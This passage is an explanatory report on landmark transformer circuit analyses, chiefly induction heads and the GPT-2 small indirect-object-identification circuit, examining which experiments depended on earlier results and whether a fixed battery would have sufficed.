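# How landmark transformer circuits were found: which experiments depended on earlier results, and whether a fixed set would have sufficed

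## What is a circuit analysis, and when does one experiment depend on another?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained neural network carries out by examining and altering its internal parts. One of their main methods is circuit analysis, in which they pick a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for its *circuit*, the subset of the model's components and connections that produces it. Four circuit analyses from 2021 to 2023 became landmarks of the field. All four were of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Researchers worked out how small transformers copy repeated text, pick the right name in a sentence, compare two years, and add numbers modulo a prime (keeping only the remainder after division by the prime).

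Each investigation was a long series of experiments. Could a fixed list, written before seeing any results, have led to the same discoveries, or did someone have to choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last? A script can run a fixed list, and a language model that takes no actions can then read the results, but open-ended choice of experiments requires a researcher or an AI agent that designs and runs them itself.

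### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that much later circuit work has borrowed. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running total kept at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, while the stream itself does no processing. Because layers only add to the stream, a late layer can directly read what a much earlier one wrote, and a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to the total.

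Two kinds of component write to the stream. *Attention heads* move information from one token position to another. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 small, the subject of two of the four investigations, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads. Each head has two jobs that a researcher can study separately. Its query and key matrices set where it looks, meaning how much weight it gives to each position up to the current one. Its value and output matrices set what it writes, given where it looked. In symbols, the output of a head at position $i$ is

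$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives to position $j$, with the weights for each $i$ adding up to one. The query and key matrices enter only through $A$, and the value and output matrices only through the product $W_O W_V$. So evidence that a head looks at a name is not yet evidence that it copies the name.

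*MLP layers* (multilayer perceptrons) are the other kind of component. They process each position separately, passing its vector through a large set of neurons, and move no information between positions. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into *logits*, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns those scores into probabilities. Circuit analysts usually measure a *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the name-picking study, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2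 small over 100,000 such sentences. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide, gives two reasons to use the logit difference rather than the probability of "Mary". First, a component that favours names in general raises both names' logits equally, so it does not change the difference. Second, logits add up roughly as the residual stream does, whereas a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

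### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

*Ablation*, also called knockout, replaces a component's output with zero or with an average to see what the model loses. The choice between the two can change the result. Suppose a head writes to the stream both that a name belongs here and that the name is Mary. Replacing the head's output with zero deletes both facts, and later components that rely on the first may fail for reasons unrelated to the name's identity. Replacing it with an average over many sentences with different names deletes only the identity. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used averages. They computed these on sentences with three unrelated names so that the average would not contain the clue the model needs, which is that one name occurs twice.

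*Activation patching* replaces a component's output with its value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The choice of the other prompt determines which information the experiment can detect. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would identify components that carry information about the sentence's language, and might reveal nothing about landmarks.

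The direction of the patch also matters, because patching in only one direction can miss part of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only if A and B both send it the right signal. Patching a wrong value for either A or B into a working run breaks the behaviour, but patching the right value for only one of them into a failing run does not restore it, because the other is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two signals, breaking one input has no visible effect, and repairing one is enough to restore the behaviour.

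*Path patching* is activation patching restricted to chosen routes from one component to another, whereas ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream. A toy circuit, again from Heimersheim and Nanda, completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Changing "Peace" everywhere breaks the completion but does not show which component uses the word. With path patching, the researcher can change "Peace" only along the path into the neuron, which breaks the completion. Changing it only along the path into the head does not, so the neuron uses "Peace" and the head does not need it.

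Wang and colleagues invented path patching for the name-picking study. The method requires four runs of the model. The first two record its internal values on the original sentence and on an altered one. In the third, the researcher inserts the sending head's output from the altered sentence, holds every other head at its original output, and records the resulting input to the receiving component. The fourth run processes the original sentence again, using the recorded input for the receiving component and changing nothing else. The change in logit difference measures how much the route between the two components matters. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) later extended the technique to any set of routes through a network.

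The *logit lens* shows a model's provisional guess at the next token without altering the model's computation. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and converts it into logits with the model's own final step. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), with examples from GPT-2. In one of them, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice. The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top guess only in the very last layers. The word must have been available before then in a form the lens does not show, and nostalgebraist noted that the lens shows only some of what is going on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible guesses for BLOOM and GPT Neo, two other language models. Nonsense from a logit lens is therefore only weak evidence that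 a layer contains nothing useful.

### Localisation and explanation

These tools are used for localisation and explanation. *Localisation* means finding which components and connections belong to a circuit; as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define it, it does not cover what those parts compute. *Explanation* means saying what each component computes and how the parts work together. In the name-picking study, a path-patching sweep localised three heads that push the output towards the right name. The claim that these heads copy whatever name they attend to needed separate evidence, from their attention patterns and from what their value and output matrices did to names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models for different languages, states that path patching alone only identifies important heads.

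*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes locating a circuit as increasingly automatic and explaining it as still largely human work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) takes the list of components as given when it tests AI agents as interpreters, and calls the work of explaining them inherently iterative. Whether explanation must be iterative is a large part of this report's question. A fixed list of experiments might well be enough to locate a circuit but not to explain it, so the two tasks need separate answers.

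### Three labels and a unit of counting

Nearly every experiment in a long investigation depends in some way on earlier ones. The kind of dependence matters more here than whether it exists, so this report uses three labels to distinguish the kinds.

- *Fixed in advance*: a researcher could have specified the experiment fully before seeing any result on the task. Patching each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn is an example.
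- *Aimed by a result*: the experiment is a standard one, but an earlier result set its target. A sweep points to three heads, say, and someone then plots where those three look.
- *Prompted by a surprise*: the question itself arose only because an earlier result was unexpected.

The labels, and the choice of label for each experiment, come from an outside reading of the papers and first-hand accounts. The research teams did not classify their own work this way, and another reader would label some experiments differently.

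This report counts a measurement or intervention made to answer one question as one experiment, however many times the model is run. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these techniques for non-experts, notes that a patching experiment in real research sweeps over layers, token positions and pairs of prompts. We count each sweep once, because counting every patch would make one sweep over the heads of GPT-2 small count as 144 experiments and dominate the total. An attention plot and an ablation of the same head count as two experiments, because the plot shows which tokens the head attends to, while the ablation tests whether the model's performance depends on the head.

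Some cases are borderline. After Wang and colleagues had found the three heads that copy the right name to the output, they knocked out all three at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. Ablation was a standard tool, but an earlier sweep had supplied the targets. "To our surprise, the circuit still worked", they write, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their original path-patching sweep on the damaged model and found other heads that were now doing the copying.

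The repeated sweep counts as prompted by a surprise, because nobody would have asked which heads had taken over if the model had not unexpectedly kept working. There is a fair case for "aimed by a result", since the technique was the same as before and only the state of the model had changed. But the label depends on what raised the question, even when the technique is routine.

### What a fixed list can replace

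An *upfront battery* is a list of experiments that researchers fix before they see any result and run on every component. Such a battery can often replace experiments that were chosen because of an earlier result. Instead of plotting the attention patterns of three chosen heads, researchers can plot them for all 144 and consult the three relevant plots later. This takes more computing time but requires no insight. An experiment prompted by a surprise is harder to replace, because someone must think of the question before seeing the surprise. Even then, the battery can require too much computation when the experiment targets a group of components. There are 487,344 ways to choose three heads out of 144, and a battery that knocked out every trio would have to repeat the path-patching sweep after each one.

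Batteries that test one component at a time can also miss interactions between components. Suppose that patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. That effect might be different if a head further upstream had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that single patches generally cannot settle whether it would be, because they seldom put the two components into the combinations of states where an interaction would show up clearly. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they were looking for was over ten times more visible (in mean square) when both components were patched jointly. On one connection in the name-picking circuit, however, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, a result that Kadu and colleagues treat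 as exploratory. Single patches would have given nearly the right answer there, but they could not have shown that it was nearly right.

It also matters when the battery is put together. For the name-picking study, a battery of the tools available at the start would include ablation, activation patching, attention plots and the logit lens, but not path patching, which the study itself produced. A battery built today would include path patching and whatever else the four investigations produced. If today's battery recovers an old circuit, that is useful to anyone who wants to analyse the next network with less effort. But it is much weaker evidence that the original researchers could have succeeded without choosing their steps as they went, because some of what they learned along the way is now in the battery.

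A third arrangement, the *scripted sequence*, lies between the upfront battery and free choice. Each step depends on earlier results through a rule written beforehand. The clearest example is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The program starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one by one, replaces what each carries with its value from a run on a different prompt, and measures how far the model's predictions have drifted from the original ones. If the extra drift is smaller than a preset threshold, the program removes the connection permanently; otherwise the connection stays.

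Every test in ACDC runs on the network as the earlier tests left it, so this is not an upfront battery. Yet nobody exercises judgement once the program has started, so dependence on earlier results alone doesn't show that an investigation needed a researcher or an agent. People choose the behaviour, the prompts, the measure of success and the size of the units before the run. Conmy and colleagues leave it to the researcher to form and test hypotheses afterwards about what the surviving components do.

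### The order in papers and the order of events

To label an experiment, one has to know what the researchers had already seen when they chose it, and published papers are a poor source for that. The biologist Peter Medawar argued in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), that a paper can have all its facts right and still misrepresent the thinking that led to the work. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the studies of repeated text and of modular addition, writes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) that the essence of an ideal paper is a short, rigorous narrative built on evidence. This is sensible advice for attracting readers, but papers written this way tend to leave out dead ends and may make a lucky find look planned.

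First-hand accounts help correct for this. Researchers have written informal posts about some of the work, and Nanda discussed two of the four topics at length in an interview for the podcast AXRP (2023). The case histories use these accounts to establish what came first where they exist, and follow the order of the paper where they don't. The case histories probably undercount surprises, because surprises are easy to leave out of a paper, although one that makes a good story may well be included.

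## How were induction heads found and tied to in-context learning?

The first of the four investigations, at the AI company Anthropic, produced two papers. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer transformer copies repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then argued that the same mechanism might account for most *in-context learning*, meaning a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better. The account of the copying mechanism has held up well, but the broader claim has needed revision, partly because of what the original experiments measured.

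### How two heads copy a repeated sequence

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and some time later A appears again. A model that has picked up the pattern should now predict B. Two attention heads in different layers can do this together:

1. At the position of B, a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends one position back and writes to the residual stream, in effect, "A came before me".
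2. At the second A, an *induction head* in a later layer searches for a position carrying that note, and so attends to B.
3. The induction head copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of B.

The algorithm stores no list of pairs, so it works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It needs two layers because a head decides how much to attend to a position based on what the residual stream holds at that position and at the current one. Without step 1, the stream at B holds only B, and nothing links it to A.

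The algebra is short. A head at position $i$ gives position $j$ the score

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

and the model turns these scores into attention weights. In the second layer, $x_j$ contains the embedding $e_j$ of the token at $j$ (its starting vector) plus whatever the first-layer heads added. If one of them is a previous-token head with value and output matrices $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$, it added $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{j-1}$. The score therefore includes the term

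$$e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

which compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the matrix in the middle gives high values when the two match, the head attends to whatever followed the earlier copy of the current token.

### From zero layers to two

Elhage and colleagues worked up to this mechanism from simpler models. They studied transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers, usually with 12 heads per layer, and started with a model that has no layers. Such a model converts the current token to a vector and the vector directly to logits. It uses no other tokens, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

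For one layer they multiplied out the model's equation into a sum of paths from input to output:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ identifies the token at position $j$, $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into logits, and $h$ runs over the heads. The first term is the zero-layer model again. Each of the others describes one head moving information from one position to another. The weights of each head therefore give two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives how strongly each token attends to each other token, and the other gives how attending to a token affects the prediction. All of this can be derived from the architecture, with the normalisation steps set aside, without looking at a trained model.

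The next step did require looking at the tables. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, and the researchers searched for the largest. They found patterns over three tokens, such as "keep … in mind". They also found mistakes that the model can't avoid because of its structure. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". They were most struck by how much of the heads' capacity went into copying, which means raising the probability of a token that had already appeared.

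To count the copying heads they needed a summary number, and they took it from the eigenvalues of the second table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it otherwise leaves alone, so a positive one here means that some mixture of tokens raises its own logits. The statistic

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

is 1 when every eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is positive and real, and near zero for a random matrix. By this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. Elhage and colleagues trusted the statistic only so far, since a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

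With a second layer, heads can build on one another. The expansion shows three ways: a second-layer head can read a first-layer head's output into its queries, its keys or its values. The paper names these Q-, K- and V-composition. The first two change where the later head attends and the third changes what it moves. The mathematics supplies this list of possibilities but cannot settle which of them a trained model uses, so the researchers scored every pair of heads. For K-composition the score was

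$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

minus its typical value for random matrices, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries and $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The result was remarkably clean. Only K-composition stood out, and it linked a single first-layer head to a handful of second-layer heads.

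The diagram was too clean because of a bug in the software behind it, which the team found after publication. The code had reordered the matrices in a way that leaves eigenvalues unchanged but alters the norm. By accident, it computed something that responds very strongly to induction heads and filters out most other composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition around it, and two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. A correct score would still have pointed to the right pair, but with more distractions, so the researchers had some luck that the bug made the puzzle look narrower than it was.

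They then examined the flagged heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next, for instance within the repeated names "Dursley" and "Potters". They also measured how one of these second-layer heads affected the logits of the next tokens. According to the paper, the hypothesis came from these observations, but one well-known paragraph could not establish it.

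Elhage and colleagues then ran a stricter test, using a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. If the heads search for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token after it, the meaning of the text should not matter. The heads showed the same attention pattern on the random tokens, which rules out the explanation that they merely track which words plausibly follow which. This test has since become the standard way to find induction heads.

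The mechanism also implies that the matrix that matches the current token against the shifted one should have positive eigenvalues, as should the matrix that copies. When the heads were plotted on these two measures, all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" raises the concern that this test is circular, since the heads had been picked for strong K-composition and the test examines the K-composition term. It answers that a strong link need not be a positive one. The bug weakens that answer a little, because the faulty score already favoured pairs that looked like induction. But the score uses a norm, which is the same for a matrix and its negative, and it did not involve the induction heads' copying matrices.

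The researchers ran a last experiment to check whether they had missed anything large by ignoring V-composition. They ran the model once and saved all its attention patterns. In a second run they kept those patterns fixed, saved each head's output and replaced it with zeros, which left only the direct path from the current token. In each later run they replaced each head's output with the one saved from the run before. Information could then pass through at most one head in the third run, two in the fourth, and so on. The differences in loss (the model's average prediction error) between runs give the contribution of paths of each length. Paths through two heads added little, and among paths through one head, those through second-layer heads mattered most. The method does not test Q- or K-composition because the attention patterns stay fixed.

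It is hard to know how closely this orderly sequence matches the order of events. The list of contributions says Chris Olah "discovered induction heads" but not how, and adds that the toy-model analysis drew heavily on earlier experiments. Olsson and colleagues later described the original finding more loosely: "it was more like we found a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms". Some steps that look like deductions in the paper may have started as observations.

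### A bump in the training curve

The start of the second paper is better documented. According to its contribution statement, Olah noticed a bump in the training curve of a two-layer model, where the loss briefly fell faster than it had just before instead of flattening steadily, as loss curves normally do. Olah proposed checking which tokens' losses had changed most across the bump, and the answer led the research to in-context learning. Catherine Olsson then did most of the work, including many rounds of experiments that the paper leaves out.

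The per-token losses gave a reason to suspect the connection. Over the bump, models got much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" in the *Harry Potter* paragraph, where the name had occurred before. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A model that had just learned to copy whatever followed a token last time would show both changes.

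To study this at scale, Olsson and colleagues needed two definitions. They measured in-context learning as the amount by which a model's loss at the 500th token of a text is lower than at the 50th. Induction heads they now defined by behaviour, since reading the weights becomes much harder once a model has MLP layers. An induction head is one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, does two things:

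- *prefix matching*: it attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token;
- *copying*: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A check on a hypothesis in the first paper had thus become the measuring instrument of the second.

The team applied it to 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and 200 snapshots each from training. The large ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots each. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (somewhat earlier in the small models). It rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Over 75% of the final amount formed in this window, as did the induction heads. One-layer models, which cannot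 form induction heads, had neither the bump nor the jump. The team calls the episode a *phase change* and compares it with grokking, the delayed jump in performance in the modular-addition study.

A coincidence in time does not show that one thing causes the other. Perhaps models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are only one of several results. The researchers ruled out scheduled changes to the training settings and repeated the training on a different dataset, with the same outcome. Their more ambitious test changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each head can mix a position's key with the key of the position before it:

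$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This builds the previous-token head's job into every head, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer smeared-key models did go through the phase change, and two-layer ones went through it earlier than usual. That is good evidence that induction is sufficient to produce the jump. As the authors acknowledge, it does not show that larger models rely on nothing else.

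The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, in which the team removed each head of the small models in turn at each training snapshot. They kept the later heads' attention patterns fixed, so the test mainly measured the effect of the heads that do the copying, not the previous-token heads that determine where those heads attend. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The team considered the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, because attention and MLP layers may interact.

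Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on large models because they would have taken too much computation. Their evidence for these models was that induction heads formed at about the same point in training as in-context learning improved, measured at coarse time resolution, along with some examples of individual heads. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the random-repeat test and also do more abstract things. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category when given lines such as "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". They rated the evidence that induction heads supply the *majority* of in-context learning as "strong, causal" in small attention-only models and "medium, correlational" in large ones.

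Outside researchers confirmed the basic mechanism in comments published with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, ablated heads in two-layer models, then substituted idealised attention patterns. Exact previous-token attention reversed 99% of the increase in loss from ablating the first head. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the token after an earlier copy of the current one reversed about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens reversed another 10%. The textbook description is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head and a decent approximation for the induction head. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 work differently, by passing along the position of the earlier copy and shifting it forward by one.

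### Which experiments depended on which

The table applies the three labels to both papers, again as an outside reading, and gives the reason for each.

| Paper | Experiment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Largest entries in one-layer weight tables | Fixed in advance | The tables follow from the path expansion |
| 2021 | Eigenvalues of the copying matrices, one layer | Aimed by a result | The tables had shown widespread copying |
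| 2021 | Composition scores for all pairs of heads | Fixed in advance | Covers every pair and every type |
| 2021 | Attention patterns on *Harry Potter* | Aimed by a result | Composition scores picked the heads |
| 2021 | Effect of an induction head on the next token's logit | Aimed by a result | Attention patterns picked the head |
| 2021 | Repeated random tokens | Aimed by a result | Tests the pattern seen on ordinary text |
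| 2021 | Eigenvalues of the matching and copying matrices | Aimed by a result | Tests the proposed mechanism |
| 2021 | Contribution of paths of each length | Fixed in advance | Covers all terms of the expansion |
| 2022 | Loss over training | Fixed in advance | Routine record of any training run |
| 2022 | Which tokens' losses changed over the bump | Prompted by a surprise | Nobody expected the bump |
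| 2022 | In-context learning over training | Aimed by a result | Per-token losses pointed to it |
| 2022 | Random-repeat scores of heads over training | Aimed by a result | Induction heads were the suspects |
| 2022 | Main directions of change in per-token losses | Fixed in advance | Treats all models and snapshots alike |
| 2022 | Training on a second dataset | Aimed by a result | Checks whether the phase change recurs |
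| 2022 | Smeared-key architecture | Prompted by a surprise | Built to explain the unexpected coincidence |
| 2022 | Ablation of each head, effect on in-context learning | Aimed by a result | Covers all heads, but the bump led to the measure |
| 2022 | Ablation of each head, compared with the phase change | Aimed by a result | The phase change defines the comparison |
| 2022 | Random-repeat scores checked against weights | Aimed by a result | Validates a measure built on the 2021 mechanism |
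| 2022 | Induction heads on translation and category tasks | Aimed by a result | Scores on random tokens qualified the heads |
| 2022 | In-context learning at other token positions | Prompted by a surprise | The score was oddly equal across models |
| 2022 | Where in a text large models gain their advantage | Prompted by a surprise | Same puzzle |

The last two rows concern the surprising finding that, after the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model showed about the same amount of in-context learning. The researchers tried token positions other than 50 and 500, but the result didn't depend on that choice. They then compared losses position by position and found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, after which all models improve by similar amounts. Other surprises did not lead to experiments. In one six-layer model, for example,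 removing a certain induction head had the opposite of the usual effect, and the paper does not establish why.

Several labels are debatable. The random-repeat test counts as aimed by a result because it uses an ordinary attention plot, but it arguably depended more heavily on earlier results, since no one had an obvious reason to feed a model repeated nonsense before seeing the heads' odd attention on *Harry Potter*. The training curve of in-context learning and the ablation of every head could be labeled as less dependent, since a team that set out to study in-context learning could have listed both beforehand. Those two rows count as aimed only because this team came to the topic through the bump.

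Every surprise also falls in the second paper, which is suspicious because that paper's contribution statement includes what someone noticed first, while the equivalent record for the first paper is three words long.

### What later work changed

Further evidence supports the narrow claim that induction heads copy repeated sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ablation experiment on synthetic token sequences. Ablating all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads did little harm.

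The broad claim depends on what "in-context learning" means. Many researchers use the term for *few-shot learning*, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and then a new case. Olsson and colleagues knew of this meaning but chose the loss-based one because it was more general. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested few-shot learning directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which other researchers had described in 2023 and 2024 and whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate. Researchers find function-vector heads by averaging each head's output over working prompts for a task, inserting that average into prompts whose example answers have been shuffled, and measuring how much this restores the right answer.

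Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. The top 2% of each did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But a head's scores on the two measures are correlated, so ablating strong induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads this way still reduced it severely.

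On the original, loss-based measure, the ranking was reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the gap shrank with size. The 2022 claim therefore partly holds for the loss-based measure but does not explain few-shot learning. In the smallest models, however, neither kind of head had much effect on that measure, whereas the 2022 ablations, all in small models, showed a clear effect. Part of this difference may be because the 2022 evidence was strongest for attention-only models, while all of Yin and Steinhardt's models have MLP layers.

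The order in which the heads form during training partly reconciles these results. In published training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They conjecture that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

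With more outcome measures and more computing power, the 2022 experiments would have raised doubts about the broad claim but would not have supplied the alternative. Few-shot tasks were familiar by then, so the experiments could have measured few-shot accuracy. But the ablations covered only small models, and in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Ablations in larger models would still have shown that induction heads mattered somewhat, because the two kinds overlap, and the score that separates them did not yet exist.

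The role of MLP layers was easier to test at the time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) covers eight small open models, all with heads that score highly on the random-repeat test. Ablating the top induction head clearly reduced copying in three of them, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP layer next to that head had a similar or larger effect. In the smallest Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 when the MLP layer was ablated and by 1.41 when the head was. The comparison is uneven because an MLP layer is a much larger part of a model than one head. Still, a fixed set of experiments that ablated every component, rather than just every head, would have included this one in 2022.

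The random-repeat test can also miss heads that copy whole words. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Models often split a word into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". If a head copies the whole word, it should raise the probability of the second token before the model has produced the first. The researchers used activation patching to test every head for this in four models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found *concept induction heads*, which attend to the end of the upcoming word, where models tend to gather its meaning. Ordinary induction heads attend to the next token instead. Across heads, scores for the two kinds of copying were not correlated.

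Ablation showed that the concept heads and token-level heads have different roles. Without the concept heads, Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Removing the token-level heads instead left it able to translate but not to copy nonsense. With the 32 strongest token-level heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". The concept heads' output also appears to be independent of language. When Feucht and colleagues took it from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about the word "child" and patched it into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

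The original experiments were unlikely to find this second route. The test that defined induction heads used repeated random tokens, which do not form words, so a head that copies only whole words had nothing to copy. Olsson and colleagues came close with their translating head, which scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying. However, they chose their examples from heads that passed the random-repeat test, and they took the translation as a sign that induction heads are versatile. Researchers could have patched every head in 2022, but they lacked a reason to measure the token after next. Feucht and colleagues found a reason in later work on where models store the meaning of a word.

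## How was the circuit for picking the right name found?

Wang and colleagues, at Redwood Research, started with a working language model, GPT-2 small, whereas the research on induction heads started with toy models and worked up to larger ones. They studied one task that GPT-2 small does well. If a sentence opens with Mary and John going to the store and breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" as the next word. The task is called *indirect object identification* because Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject.

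The team generated sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, with the two names in either order. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because other words can also follow "to". The study therefore explains why the model prefers Mary to John but doesn't address why it expects a name.

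In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, and Ryan Greenblatt, also at Redwood, recall some of the background. Shlegeris had suggested that the team "find the biggest circuit ever". The researchers chose this task largely because it is crisp and algorithmic, which made success more likely. They called the approach "streetlight interpretability" and acknowledged that the task probably makes interpretability look easier than it is. Greenblatt took roughly the opposite approach, studying how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" because that choice matters a lot to a model's loss. Greenblatt found many overlapping heuristics with no short way to write them down, and most of that work was never published.

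The sentences come from templates, so a script can produce any altered version of them. This helps equally whether the experiments are fixed in advance or chosen along the way. Producing altered versions would be much harder for a task involving "is" and "was".

### The finished circuit

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

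| Type | Heads | Works at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first "John" | first "John" | lets induction heads find this spot |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | word after the first "John" | same signal by another route |
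| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | names | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last word | varies | takes over if the name movers fail |

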